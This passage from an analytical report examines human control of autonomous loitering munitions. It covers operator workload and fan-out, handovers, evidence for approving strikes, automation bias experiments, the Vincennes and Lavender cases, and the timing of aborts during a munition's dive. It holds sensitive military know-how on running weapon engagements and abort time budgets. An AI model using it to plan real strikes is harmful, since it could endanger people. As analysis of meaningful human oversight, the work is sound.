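Staffing also contributed. Hawley found that the Army had tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at battery and battalion level and had trained them in routine drills. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a July 2003 briefing that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to follow everything else in the air. The Army later tested a larger fire coordination centre because it no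 longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. That test still produced too many shoot-downs of friendly aircraft, which Hawley linked partly to poor training and lost network connections.

Forces with newer equipment still shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to a preliminary military assessment (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

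After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off. The commander of the hypothetical mission could similarly delay the search until staff have confirmed the link to higher headquarters, loaded the current codes and received a fresh list of friendly positions.

### One named person for each munition

At any moment, exactly one named person should hold authority over each munition. If two people can direct it, they may send contradictory orders, or each may assume that the other is watching. Colleagues who see something wrong should still be able to call for a halt, but only the named person may move the munition or approve its attack. A commander who wants to direct it personally should formally take it over first.

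A division of work between commanders can easily break down, as it did in the last session of the 2021 exercise. Two commanders ran one team's swarm, one responsible for the west of their area and the other for the east. They sat in the same room and could talk, but neither could see an order the other was preparing until it had been sent. By the final minutes both were sending vehicles to the east side and had to coordinate aloud. Adams and colleagues could not work out afterwards who had ordered what, because the log did not record which commander had issued each order.

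A safe handover between operators has four steps:

1. The outgoing operator names the munitions and describes their condition, any targets they have found and any unanswered questions.
2. The incoming operator repeats the main points and checks them against the screen.
3. The incoming operator accepts, and each munition confirms that it now takes orders from the new station.
4. The log records both names and the time for each munition.

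The outgoing operator keeps authority until the third step is complete. Nobody should hand over a munition during an engagement. Handing over four munitions at 30 seconds each takes two minutes and occupies both operators, so the best time is between search periods, when the munitions are waiting outside the area. If an operator's station fails, authority should pass to a person named before launch.

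### How many munitions one operator can supervise

Researchers who study teams of people and robots call the number of systems that one person can manage the fan-out. The basic formula is:

systems per operator = (time a system can be left alone + time it needs) / time it needs

Suppose an operator can leave each munition alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds to check it. Each cycle lasts 120 seconds, enough for 120 / 20 = 6 checks. The invented mission's twelve munitions would need 240 seconds of attention per cycle, so it needs at least two operators.

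Even six is optimistic, because the formula assumes that all munitions need the same attention, that they need it one at a time, and that the operator switches between them instantly and has no other work. The result also depends on what "can be left alone" means. An operator could supervise twelve munitions if each could fly unattended for 220 seconds, but a commander who reaches that number by accepting older information has changed the standard without making the munitions safer.

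Later versions of the formula add waiting time to the time a system needs. A munition may wait because the operator is busy with another one, has not noticed that it needs attention, or has to recall what it was doing. The result becomes 100 / (20 + waiting time) + 1. A 13-second wait reduces it from 6 to about 4.

The wait grows with the number of munitions. The table uses a standard queueing model, originally for a mechanic who looks after several machines. In this model, the 100 and 20 seconds are averages, and individual times vary at random.

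| Munitions per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 8 s |
| 4 | 60% | 13 s |
| 6 | 81% | 28 s |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 121 s |

With twelve munitions, each waits two minutes on average and flies almost five kilometres in that time. Four munitions per operator is the largest number that fits both the table and the corrected formula, so the mission should have three operators, each responsible for one row of four squares.

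An operator's average workload also doesn't show how many systems may need attention at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, measured how often a person had to help a single robot and estimated that ten such robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages don't limit how many robots may call at once or how long they may wait. The robots in the study can pause until help arrives, whereas a munition in flight has to keep flying and using fuel while it waits.

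Adding operators does not remove this problem if one commander has to approve every attack. One sweep of the whole area produces about six matches in 21 minutes. At 20 seconds each, they take up only two minutes of the commander's time. But if they arrive at random, there is still about a 39% chance that at least two arrive within 20 seconds of each other. The chance would be higher if the radars belonged to one battery and switched on together. The commander should decide before launch which match to examine first when two overlap, and what the other munition does in the meantime.

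### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence that one person can direct far more than four or six systems comes from DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held exercises in mock towns about every six months. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team's attempt to let a single operator command more than 150 vehicles. Adams and colleagues, who worked on another team, measured the workload of its two commanders during the final exercise at Fort Campbell.

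The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. On the main days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real drones and ground vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones. The commander launched a prepared plan or chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could select suitable vehicles and send them. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and other sensors recorded speech and noise. Neural networks estimated several kinds of workload from these data. The researchers combined the estimates every five seconds into a score out of 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

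Over twelve sessions, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) reached that level. The commanders often completed their missions under difficult conditions, and Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title.

The overload came in clusters. During a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range while the commander tried to launch every vehicle and clear blockages. Later in the same session, one overload lasted more than three and a half minutes as the commander worked out which vehicles were still active. The longest came the next day during network trouble and lasted four and a quarter minutes, in which time one of the munitions would fly more than ten kilometres.

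The measurements also have gaps. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from an older model, although they expected vision to be a main source of load. The noise meter failed in every session that used it. Both commanders had helped develop the system. Colleagues watched for safety, changed batteries and sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue.

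The greatest limitation of OFFSET as evidence about weapons is that its targets were easy to identify. DARPA marked hostile fighters, civilians and explosives with printed codes, which the robots' software looked up in a table, so the commanders did not have to decide whether a doubtful signal came from a radar or a bus. OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one trained person can move a hundred robots around a town, but little evidence that one person can judge their attacks.

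Low workload does not prove good awareness either, since an operator may be calm because they have missed something. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure awareness directly. Participants used a tablet to guide a swarm searching for one target and to mark hazards the swarm did not know about. A command centre could test its operators similarly by stopping a rehearsal and asking which munition is closest to a village.

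### Does directing a group control each attack?

According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the swarm commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. Nobody could drive a hundred vehicles individually. The comparison works well for movement. If twelve munitions are identical, it rarely matters which one searches the northern row, so the commander loses little by letting software choose.

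Sometimes it matters which vehicle is chosen. One OFFSET commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could no longer be trusted to choose vehicles because it was mixing real drones with simulated ones. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to pick vehicles one by one and lost the advantage of directing a group when individual control was most important.

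Choosing what to attack is harder to delegate than choosing which munition to send. An order to "destroy the radars in the northern row" covers a radar in an open field and one beside a clinic. The order gives the commander control over both attacks only if the commander would approve both, or if someone examines each before the strike. A very uniform group of targets, such as radars on an empty island, might meet the first condition, but the targets in the invented mission's valley do not.

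Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue for broader orders in *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, which is separate from Devitt's paper on the same idea. They argue that the usual notion of human control assumes micromanagement and holds back more capable machines. They prefer mission command, in which leaders state their intent and the risk they accept, and subordinates decide how to carry out that intent. But mission command relies on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and when they assess whether machines can satisfy its principles, they answer "Yes and No" for several.

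*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) examines the conditions under which people direct swarms in emergencies. Whether control is meaningful depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether operators can override the system and how their organisation judges their decisions. The report does not settle how to tell meaningful control from a mere procedure.

For the invented mission, the commander can combine both approaches by giving group orders for the search and keeping consent mode for the strikes. If a large swarm finds targets faster than people can examine them, the software can limit each operator to one proposed attack at a time while the other munitions keep circling. Some radars will switch off or drive away before an operator can examine the proposed attacks on them.

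## Judging whether an engagement is justified

In consent mode, a munition that finds a match keeps circling until someone answers. The operator examines the match and the commander approves or refuses the attack. Whoever approves an attack must be able to say why it is right to strike this object now, rather than just press a button.

### Five answers before approval

The person should be able to answer five questions before approving an attack or, in veto mode, before letting it proceed. The answers below are for a hypothetical match by munition 4.

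| Question | A sufficient answer | An insufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | A truck-mounted air-defence radar of a listed type, in a field north of the river | "Match 4" |
| On what evidence? | Its signal fits, and a picture taken 20 seconds ago shows a raised antenna | The software is 92% confident |
| Why is it lawful to attack now? | It is an enemy radar, still transmitting, inside the area, and no friendly radar is nearby | The commander approved radars before launch |
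| What civilian harm do we expect? | Probably none, since the nearest house is 400 metres away and the road is empty | The system reported none |
| What would change the decision? | A vehicle stopping beside it, or the truck driving towards the houses | Nothing |

The survey and the legal adviser's work before launch supply many of the answers, so during the mission the operator mainly must check the evidence and the surroundings. The last question, what would change the decision, is the easiest to skip. An operator who cannot answer it has probably not considered how the match could be wrong, and will not know what to watch for while the munition dives. In veto mode silence counts as approval, so an operator who cannot answer the questions in time should veto.

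*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control first on knowledge of the weapon and of the situation on the ground. It lists three ways this knowledge fails: people do not understand the system, trust it too much or know too little about its surroundings. An operator who knows the munition perfectly may still be unable to assess the harm to civilians.

### Showing the evidence against a match

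An operator needs to see evidence against a match as well as for it. On a sweep of the whole area, about a third of the matches would be wrong, so the odds that a given match is a real radar start at about 2 to 1. Suppose pictures show a raised antenna on 80% of real radars and on 10% of the vehicles that the software mistakes for radars (invented figures). By Bayes' rule, seeing an antenna multiplies the odds by 80/10, which raises them to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of a real radar. Seeing no antenna multiplies the original odds by 20/90, which lowers the chance to 31%. If the screen showed only the matching signal and not the missing antenna, the operator would not learn that the object was more likely to be something else.

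The munition's report should already give the age of each picture, what no sensor could check and the time left to decide. For each match, the screen should also offer:

- the evidence for and against it side by side
- the likeliest alternative, such as a civilian weather radar, with a reference picture of both
- the software's confidence, but only after the operator has recorded a first opinion

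Hiding the confidence score at first adds a few seconds, but it lets the operator form an opinion from the picture and the map before learning which answer the software rates most likely.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the seven minutes before the crew fired.

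The mistake began with an identification query. A crew member received a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and reported the contact as an F-14. The airliner had not sent that code. The equipment was still set to the distance of the airfield, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the classification.

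Other facts also seemed to suggest an attack. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and an Iranian patrol aircraft was in a good position to guide one. The airliner was flying towards the ship, a few miles off the centre line of its air corridor, and its pilots did not answer repeated warnings.

The radar correctly measured the aircraft's altitude as it climbed. But the crew member who kept the team informed about aircraft began to report, and eventually to shout, that it was descending and speeding up, even though that person's own console would have shown a steady climb. A medical team that examined the case suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story rejects the data that contradict it. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of them, which would also have shown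 the climb. The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

Captain Will Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and had less than a minute to make the final decision. He decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Errors about the aircraft persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the aircraft in his first public account as diving and outside its corridor, and that the investigation found both statements wrong.

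Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and faulted the air-defence adviser for not confirming it. Crowe doubted that this one item would have settled the matter, and argued that nobody can double-check all the data in battle. He was right about that, but a crew may still have time to check the one item that would change the decision. If someone had said beforehand "we hold fire if it is climbing", a glance at either console would have been enough to warn the crew.

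Later accounts differ about the ship's Aegis combat system. Puscas wrote that the crew trusted its identification too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation supports neither version. Crowe explained that Aegis was never meant to identify an aircraft's type and left that to people. The crew misidentified the aircraft themselves, then misread accurate measurements to fit their identification.

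### Three meanings of "explanation"

When an operator asks for an explanation, the word can mean three different things.

| What it explains | Example | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | It compares the timing of radar pulses with a library of recorded signals | Engineers and test reports |
| Why it chose this target | Pulse timing and frequency matched, but shape did not | The munition's software |
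| Why attacking is right | This radar threatens aircraft due in 20 minutes, and the strike will probably harm no civilians | A person who will answer for the attack |

Knowing how the model works is most useful before launch, when the commander has to foresee its mistakes. This does not require much technical training. As Just Security points out, nobody expects commanders to know the physics of bullets in depth, and they do not need to write code to understand the risks of a particular weapon.

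An explanation of why the software chose a target helps the operator find errors in the match. But the explanation can be accurate even when the attack would be wrong, for instance because the target is a friendly unit's radar or an ambulance has stopped beside it.

Only a person can justify an attack, because that requires weighing the expected deaths against the military advantage and being prepared to defend the result to others. Software can collect the material for this judgement, such as the distance to the nearest house or the times of friendly flights, and could even generate a statement that the attack is proportionate. A well-tested program might also weigh these things more consistently than a tired officer, so its advice might be worth having. But an officer who follows that advice has not justified the attack unless they can defend the conclusion in their own words.

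### Do machine explanations improve decisions?

Explanations meant to help people catch a machine's mistakes can also make those mistakes more convincing. Kahn and colleagues draw on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

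A command centre can test its explanations in rehearsal by counting approvals of correct and incorrect matches separately. Suppose operators judge 20 of each. Without explanations, they approve 16 correct and 8 incorrect matches, so they decide 28 of the 40 cases rightly. With explanations, they approve 19 correct and 13 incorrect matches, so they decide only 26 rightly. In this invented example, the operators trust the system more and would probably say in a survey that the explanations helped, but they make slightly worse decisions. An explanation is useful if it increases approval of correct matches without a similar increase for incorrect ones.

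### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on advice in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with partly or fully hidden features belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct.

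People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes people who followed good advice, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI, meaning knowledge, familiarity and experience, switched after AI advice 20% of the time, those in the middle 25% and those with the most 16%. A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to follow a machine's advice, which is a reason not to rely on a one-hour introduction for operators. But the researchers did not assign anyone to training, so something else about these groups could explain the difference.

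Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This is a reason to train operators to recognise radars without help as well as to use the software.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against a guide. When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill in the practice rounds and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly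 distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment does not establish this. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later. The cadets had also chosen a military career. None of the participants were tired or under fire. The experiment tested only whether people act on wrong advice (errors of commission), not whether they miss something because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission).

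Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. They report it in about 45% of the counted rounds in both groups, but this figure is probably too high. The number of counted rounds is close to what we would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice, so they seem to have counted people who were already right as having rejected the advice. The same method would understate automation bias, since people who already had the wrong answer could not switch to it.

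The rates are much higher when people are unsure and never learn whether they were right. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

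| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its agreement was worthless too, yet participants who kept their answers after it agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident. In the online experiment, robots that talked with participants changed their minds slightly more often than one that only displayed its answer (68% to 69% against 65%), although the conversation added no evidence about the image. A fluent explanation might also persuade people without adding evidence.

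An unsure person who defers to a better adviser is acting sensibly, and these participants could not discover that the advice was random. Operators are in much the same position if they don't learn the results of strikes until hours later. However, the experiment tested memory more than target recognition, and its participants were not trained soldiers, so the percentages do not apply directly to a command centre.

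### Measuring the person's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. They use information theory to calculate how much uncertainty about the person's choice remains for someone who already knows the machine's output:

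person's share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

X is the person's choice to attack or not, and Y is the machine's classification of the object. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with only one possible outcome has an entropy of 0.

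Suppose that in a rehearsal the software examines 100 objects and classifies 50 of them as radars. The operator approves attacks on 40 of these, refuses the other 10, and never attacks an object that the software has not classified as a radar. The probability is then 0.4 that an object is classified as a radar and attacked, 0.1 that it is classified as a radar but not attacked, and 0.5 that it is neither classified as a radar nor attacked.

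1. The joint entropy H(X,Y) is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.36 bits.
2. The software divides the objects equally, so H(Y) is 1 bit.
3. The operator attacks 40% of the objects and spares 60%, so H(X) is 0.97 bits.
4. The operator's share is (1.36 − 1) / 0.97, or about 37%.

If the operator had approved all 50 matches, every choice would have followed from the software's classification. H(X,Y), H(Y) and H(X) would all be 1 bit, and the share would be (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. If the operator had refused one match, the share would be about 7%. The calculation has to include the objects that the software dismissed, because if the staff counted only the matches and the operator approved all of them, H(X) would be 0 and the share would be undefined.

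Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model weapon whose operator makes the final decision on every attack. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who wants the same outcomes as the designers. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share drops below 20%. The share is the same in consent and veto mode, as long as time pressure has no effect. Requiring a human decision therefore does not guarantee that the human has much influence on the result.

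People's share of responsibility is often close to what the model predicts for an ideal person, but it can be much higher. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students inspect simulated factory products. The students saw a rectangle whose length suggested whether the product was defective, along with a red or green signal from a classification system. In three of the four combinations of task difficulty and system accuracy, their average share was within 13 percentage points of the ideal person's. But when the task was hard for the students and the system was accurate, their share averaged 46%, compared with 12% for an ideal person. In that case, they would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangle and always following the signal.

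The measure thus shows how much influence a person has, but not how well they use it. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every object would score 100%, while one who studied every match and correctly agreed each time would score 0%. Good decisions can also score low when targets are rare. If the munitions examine 200 objects and report six matches, an operator who refuses exactly the two wrong ones scores only 19%, because the software has already dismissed the other 194. The commander should treat a score near zero as a reason to find out whether the operator is examining the matches, and should not set a target score.

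### Lavender and the reported 20-second reviews

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli military system, describe officers approving attacks with hardly any examination. Lavender provides information about people, and officers decide whether to attack them, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation of the Lavender system in April 2024 and shared their sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The +972 article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), reported that the Israeli army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. A passage quoted by Longreads (2024) alleges that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the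 raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it called its information systems merely tools for analysts, who have orders to examine each target independently and verify that a strike would comply with international law and the IDF's own restrictions. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. The IDF's published response adds that it directs strikes only at military targets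 and military operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early claim that reviews lasted seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so even a careful reviewer who consulted only their output could be misled.

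What the reviewers examined matters more than how long they took. Checking that a listed person is male can expose a mistake only if the person is a woman; a civilian man would pass whether the check took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. If the military's account is correct, a short final check could follow a long independent examination and be adequate. If commanders told their staff to accept a low level of confidence, a reviewer who obeyed was not necessarily showing automation bias. The fault then lay in the order, and better training for reviewers would not have corrected it.

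### Testing the remedies

A commander could require a minimum review time, such as by blocking approval until a match has been on the screen for a minute. Reviewing the six or so matches from a sweep of the invented mission's whole area would then take only about six minutes. But the chance that at least two overlap, so that one has to wait, would rise from about 39% with 20-second reviews to about 80%. The delay is also useless if the reviewer spends it looking at the same confidence score. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment by Buçinca and others on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think analytically reduced their overtrust in AI. They suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Meal planning is very different from targeting, but the finding supports showing the software's confidence score only after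 the minute has passed.

A second reviewer helps most if the two people judge separately. If each catches 70% of wrong matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if the second reviewer sees that the first has approved, and so catches only a fifth of the first one's mistakes, 24% of wrong matches will get through. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, and the investigation could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. The second reviewer should therefore see the original pictures and measurements and record an answer before learning the first reviewer's. Adding a second reviewer can also mean missing more real targets. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of real radars, their errors are independent, and either can block an attack, 19% of the radars will escape.

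Planted test cases are matches that the staff know to be wrong and mix in with the others to see whether reviewers notice. They measure performance directly, which neither approval rates nor Douer and Meyer's score can do. The staff should also plant correct matches that look doubtful, or a reviewer could pass by refusing everything. Small tests prove little, since a reviewer who catches all of ten planted errors could still be missing a quarter of such errors. The cases must also resemble the mistakes the munitions actually make. Rehearsals are the best place for them, because during a mission they distract from real matches, and a reviewer who suspects a test may approve an attack assuming nothing will happen.

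Reviewers can also record their reasons before they decide. If the form offers "matches target profile" as a choice, most will soon select it by habit. A stricter rule requires them to name one thing they saw themselves and one thing that would change their mind. They can say this aloud in about ten seconds: "Antenna raised, road empty; I would stop for any vehicle at the gate." People can invent a reason for a decision already made, so staff should compare a sample of the recorded reasons with the pictures. If there is no time to give a reason, the munition should keep circling.

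All four remedies act at the last moment. Just Security recommends also countering operators' biases earlier, during design and command, and the invented mission's figures support this. A sweep of the whole area produces two wrong matches on average, and two independent reviewers who each miss 30% of wrong matches would let through an average of 0.18. Excluding the main road and the villages reduces the average to 0.2 wrong matches, and a single reviewer of the same ability would then let through an average of 0.06.

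## Stopping or redirecting a system in time

An attack can become wrong after the commander approves it but before the munition arrives, for instance because a minibus has stopped beside the targeted radar. Additional Protocol I requires the people responsible to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. For this reason, the ICRC wants autonomous weapons designed so that users can monitor the situation, intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A weapon without these features would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it.

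The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS was looser. It joined timely deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a weapon with only a timer could have met the requirement, even though a timer set for minute 90 would not protect people in a minibus that arrived at minute 50.

### From asking for data to self-destruction

The staff of the invented mission can intervene in seven ways, listed here from mildest to strongest.

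| Intervention | Effect | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more data | The munition takes another picture or circles for a second look | Operator |
| Change a limit | The munition searches a smaller or larger area, for a shorter or longer time | Operator to tighten, commander to widen |
| Withhold consent | The munition keeps circling | Operator or commander |
| Abort one engagement | The munition turns away from its target | Operator, without asking anyone |
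| Recall | The munition leaves the search area | Operator for one munition, commander for all twelve |
| Deactivate | The warhead becomes safe and the search software stops | Commander, or operator in an emergency |
| Self-destruct | The munition explodes where the staff choose | Commander, or operator if the munition is about to endanger people |

The operator should choose the mildest intervention that will work in time, because the strongest ones are irreversible and can do harm themselves. Self-destruction over a village, for example, scatters fragments over the people the order was meant to protect. An operator who cannot reach the commander should be able to order any of the last four interventions alone, but only the commander should resume a stopped mission.

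An abort has to cover the target as well as the munition. If one munition turns away from a radar beside a clinic, but the radar stays on the shared target list, the software may assign the radar to another munition a minute later. The abort order should block the target until the commander lifts the block.

The staff also have to plan where the munition goes after an abort. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) quotes a provision of the European Union's AI Act that requires overseers to be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". The act does not cover military systems, but the idea is useful. A factory robot can stand still, but a winged munition has to keep flying with a live warhead while its fuel runs down. Some loitering munitions can return for recovery. Others have no means of landing and destroy themselves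 after an abort, so the staff need to choose empty ground for this before launch.

### Why anyone may call a halt

The first person to notice the minibus may be an image analyst, a liaison officer on the telephone to an aid organisation, or a soldier on a hillside. According to the ICRC, those who decide on attacks must use information from all sources reasonably available to them, and must keep collecting it during the attack as far as feasible. That information includes a warning from a junior analyst.

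The simplest rule is that anyone who sees a protected object says "halt" and the munition's number, and the operator aborts before asking why. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be commercial, but the remark did not lead to a decisive check. The crew believed their ship was under attack, so a pause would have seemed dangerous. A pause usually does much less harm in a radar hunt.

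Even if nervous colleagues halt some good attacks by mistake, the munitions lose little flying time. Suppose people call ten halts during the mission, nine of them mistaken, and each mistake sends one munition back to circle for two minutes. The mistakes use 18 minutes of the 18 hours that the twelve munitions can fly between them, or less than 2%. A radar or two might escape as a result, but the one correct halt might save everyone in the minibus.

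The enemy could call a false halt by imitating a friendly voice on the radio, so callers outside the command centre need a way to prove who they are. Rank is a more common problem, since a junior analyst may hesitate to interrupt a commander who has just approved a strike. The commander can make it easier to speak up by rehearsing halts and never punishing anyone for a mistaken one.

### The time budget for a dive

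Loitering gives "the targeter time to decide when and what to strike", according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017). Most of that time is gone once the munition dives. A dive from 3 kilometres away at 60 metres per second lasts 50 seconds. The table assumes that the munition reports its planned strike just as it starts to dive, as it might in veto mode. The delays are invented, like the rest of the mission.

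| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds since the dive began | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report reaches the screen | 2 | 2 | 2,880 m |
| The operator notices it | 10 | 12 | 2,280 m |
| The operator assesses the target | 25 | 37 | 780 m |
| The abort order reaches the munition | 2 | 39 | 660 m |
| The munition turns away | 3 | 42 | 480 m |

The operator has eight seconds to spare. If another munition occupies the operator for the first 20 seconds, the abort takes 62 seconds and comes 12 seconds after impact. A dive from 1.5 kilometres lasts 25 seconds, so the munition hits while the operator is still assessing the target. With these delays, nobody can stop a dive that starts less than 2,520 metres from its target.

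Eight spare seconds will not always be enough, because people do not always take the average time. If the total time is normally distributed with a mean of 42 seconds and a standard deviation of eight, about one abort in six will be late. For 99 aborts in 100 to be in time, the operator would need about 61 seconds, and the dive would have to start more than 3.6 kilometres away. Workload adds to the problem. With four munitions per operator, the staffing that suited the search, the average wait for attention was 13 seconds.

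Better equipment can save some of this time. A distinctive sound might cut the ten seconds for noticing to three, and a screen that already shows the evidence for and against a match shortens the assessment. Aborting first and assessing afterwards saves the most time. Without the 25 seconds of assessment, the sequence takes 17 seconds, which is short enough even for a dive from 1.5 kilometres. But an operator in veto mode who aborts every dive that nobody has examined is in effect working in consent mode, and the interrupted dives waste fuel.

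Nayak and colleagues, who write about cyber weapons, score the time for intervention by the interval between when people can observe an action and when it becomes irreversible. For the munition this interval is 43 seconds, because the report takes two seconds to arrive and no order works in the last five. Noticing and assessing take 35 of those seconds. On their scale from 0 (no interval) to 1 (hours or more), the dive would score close to 0.

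They also score the ability to override a system, giving 1 to an abort that is always available and 0.5 to one that depends on a channel that may fail, such as the munition's radio link. They combine this score with others, such as one for the quality of the records, using weights chosen for illustration. A weighted total can hide a serious weakness. In their example, a weapon with perfect scores elsewhere passes with an override score of 0.60, although their standard for that item is about 0.93. They therefore require a check of each item as well as the total. A commander has the same reason not to let excellent records make up for an unreliable abort.

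### What the budget means for consent and veto mode

Veto mode is a weak safeguard on this mission because it works only if the dive is long enough and the operator is free, and the commander cannot guarantee either. In consent mode, the operator assesses the match while the munition circles, so the 25 seconds this takes do not use up dive time. The radar may drive away in the meantime, but the munition will not strike just because the operator was busy.

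The operator still needs to be able to abort an attack after approving it. Someone who has just examined the target and is still watching it might notice a new arrival in three seconds and decide to abort in another five. The report, the order and the turn take seven more, so the whole abort takes 15 seconds, or 900 metres of the dive. In a dive from 3 kilometres, the operator can respond to anything that happens in the first 35 seconds. In a dive from 1.5 kilometres, the operator can respond only to what happens in the first ten.

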